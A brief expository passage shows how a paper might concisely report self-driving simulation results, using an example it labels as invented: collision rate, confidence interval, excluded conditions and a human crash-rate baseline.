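A paper could report much of this in a few sentences, as in this example with invented results: "In 12 million km of simulated town driving, at an average of 20 km/h and among cautious copies of itself, the policy had four collisions and no road departures. That is one collision per 3 million km, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 11 million km. We excluded no collisions and did not simulate pedestrians, darkness or rain. The average US vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 466,000 km, across all road types and weather."
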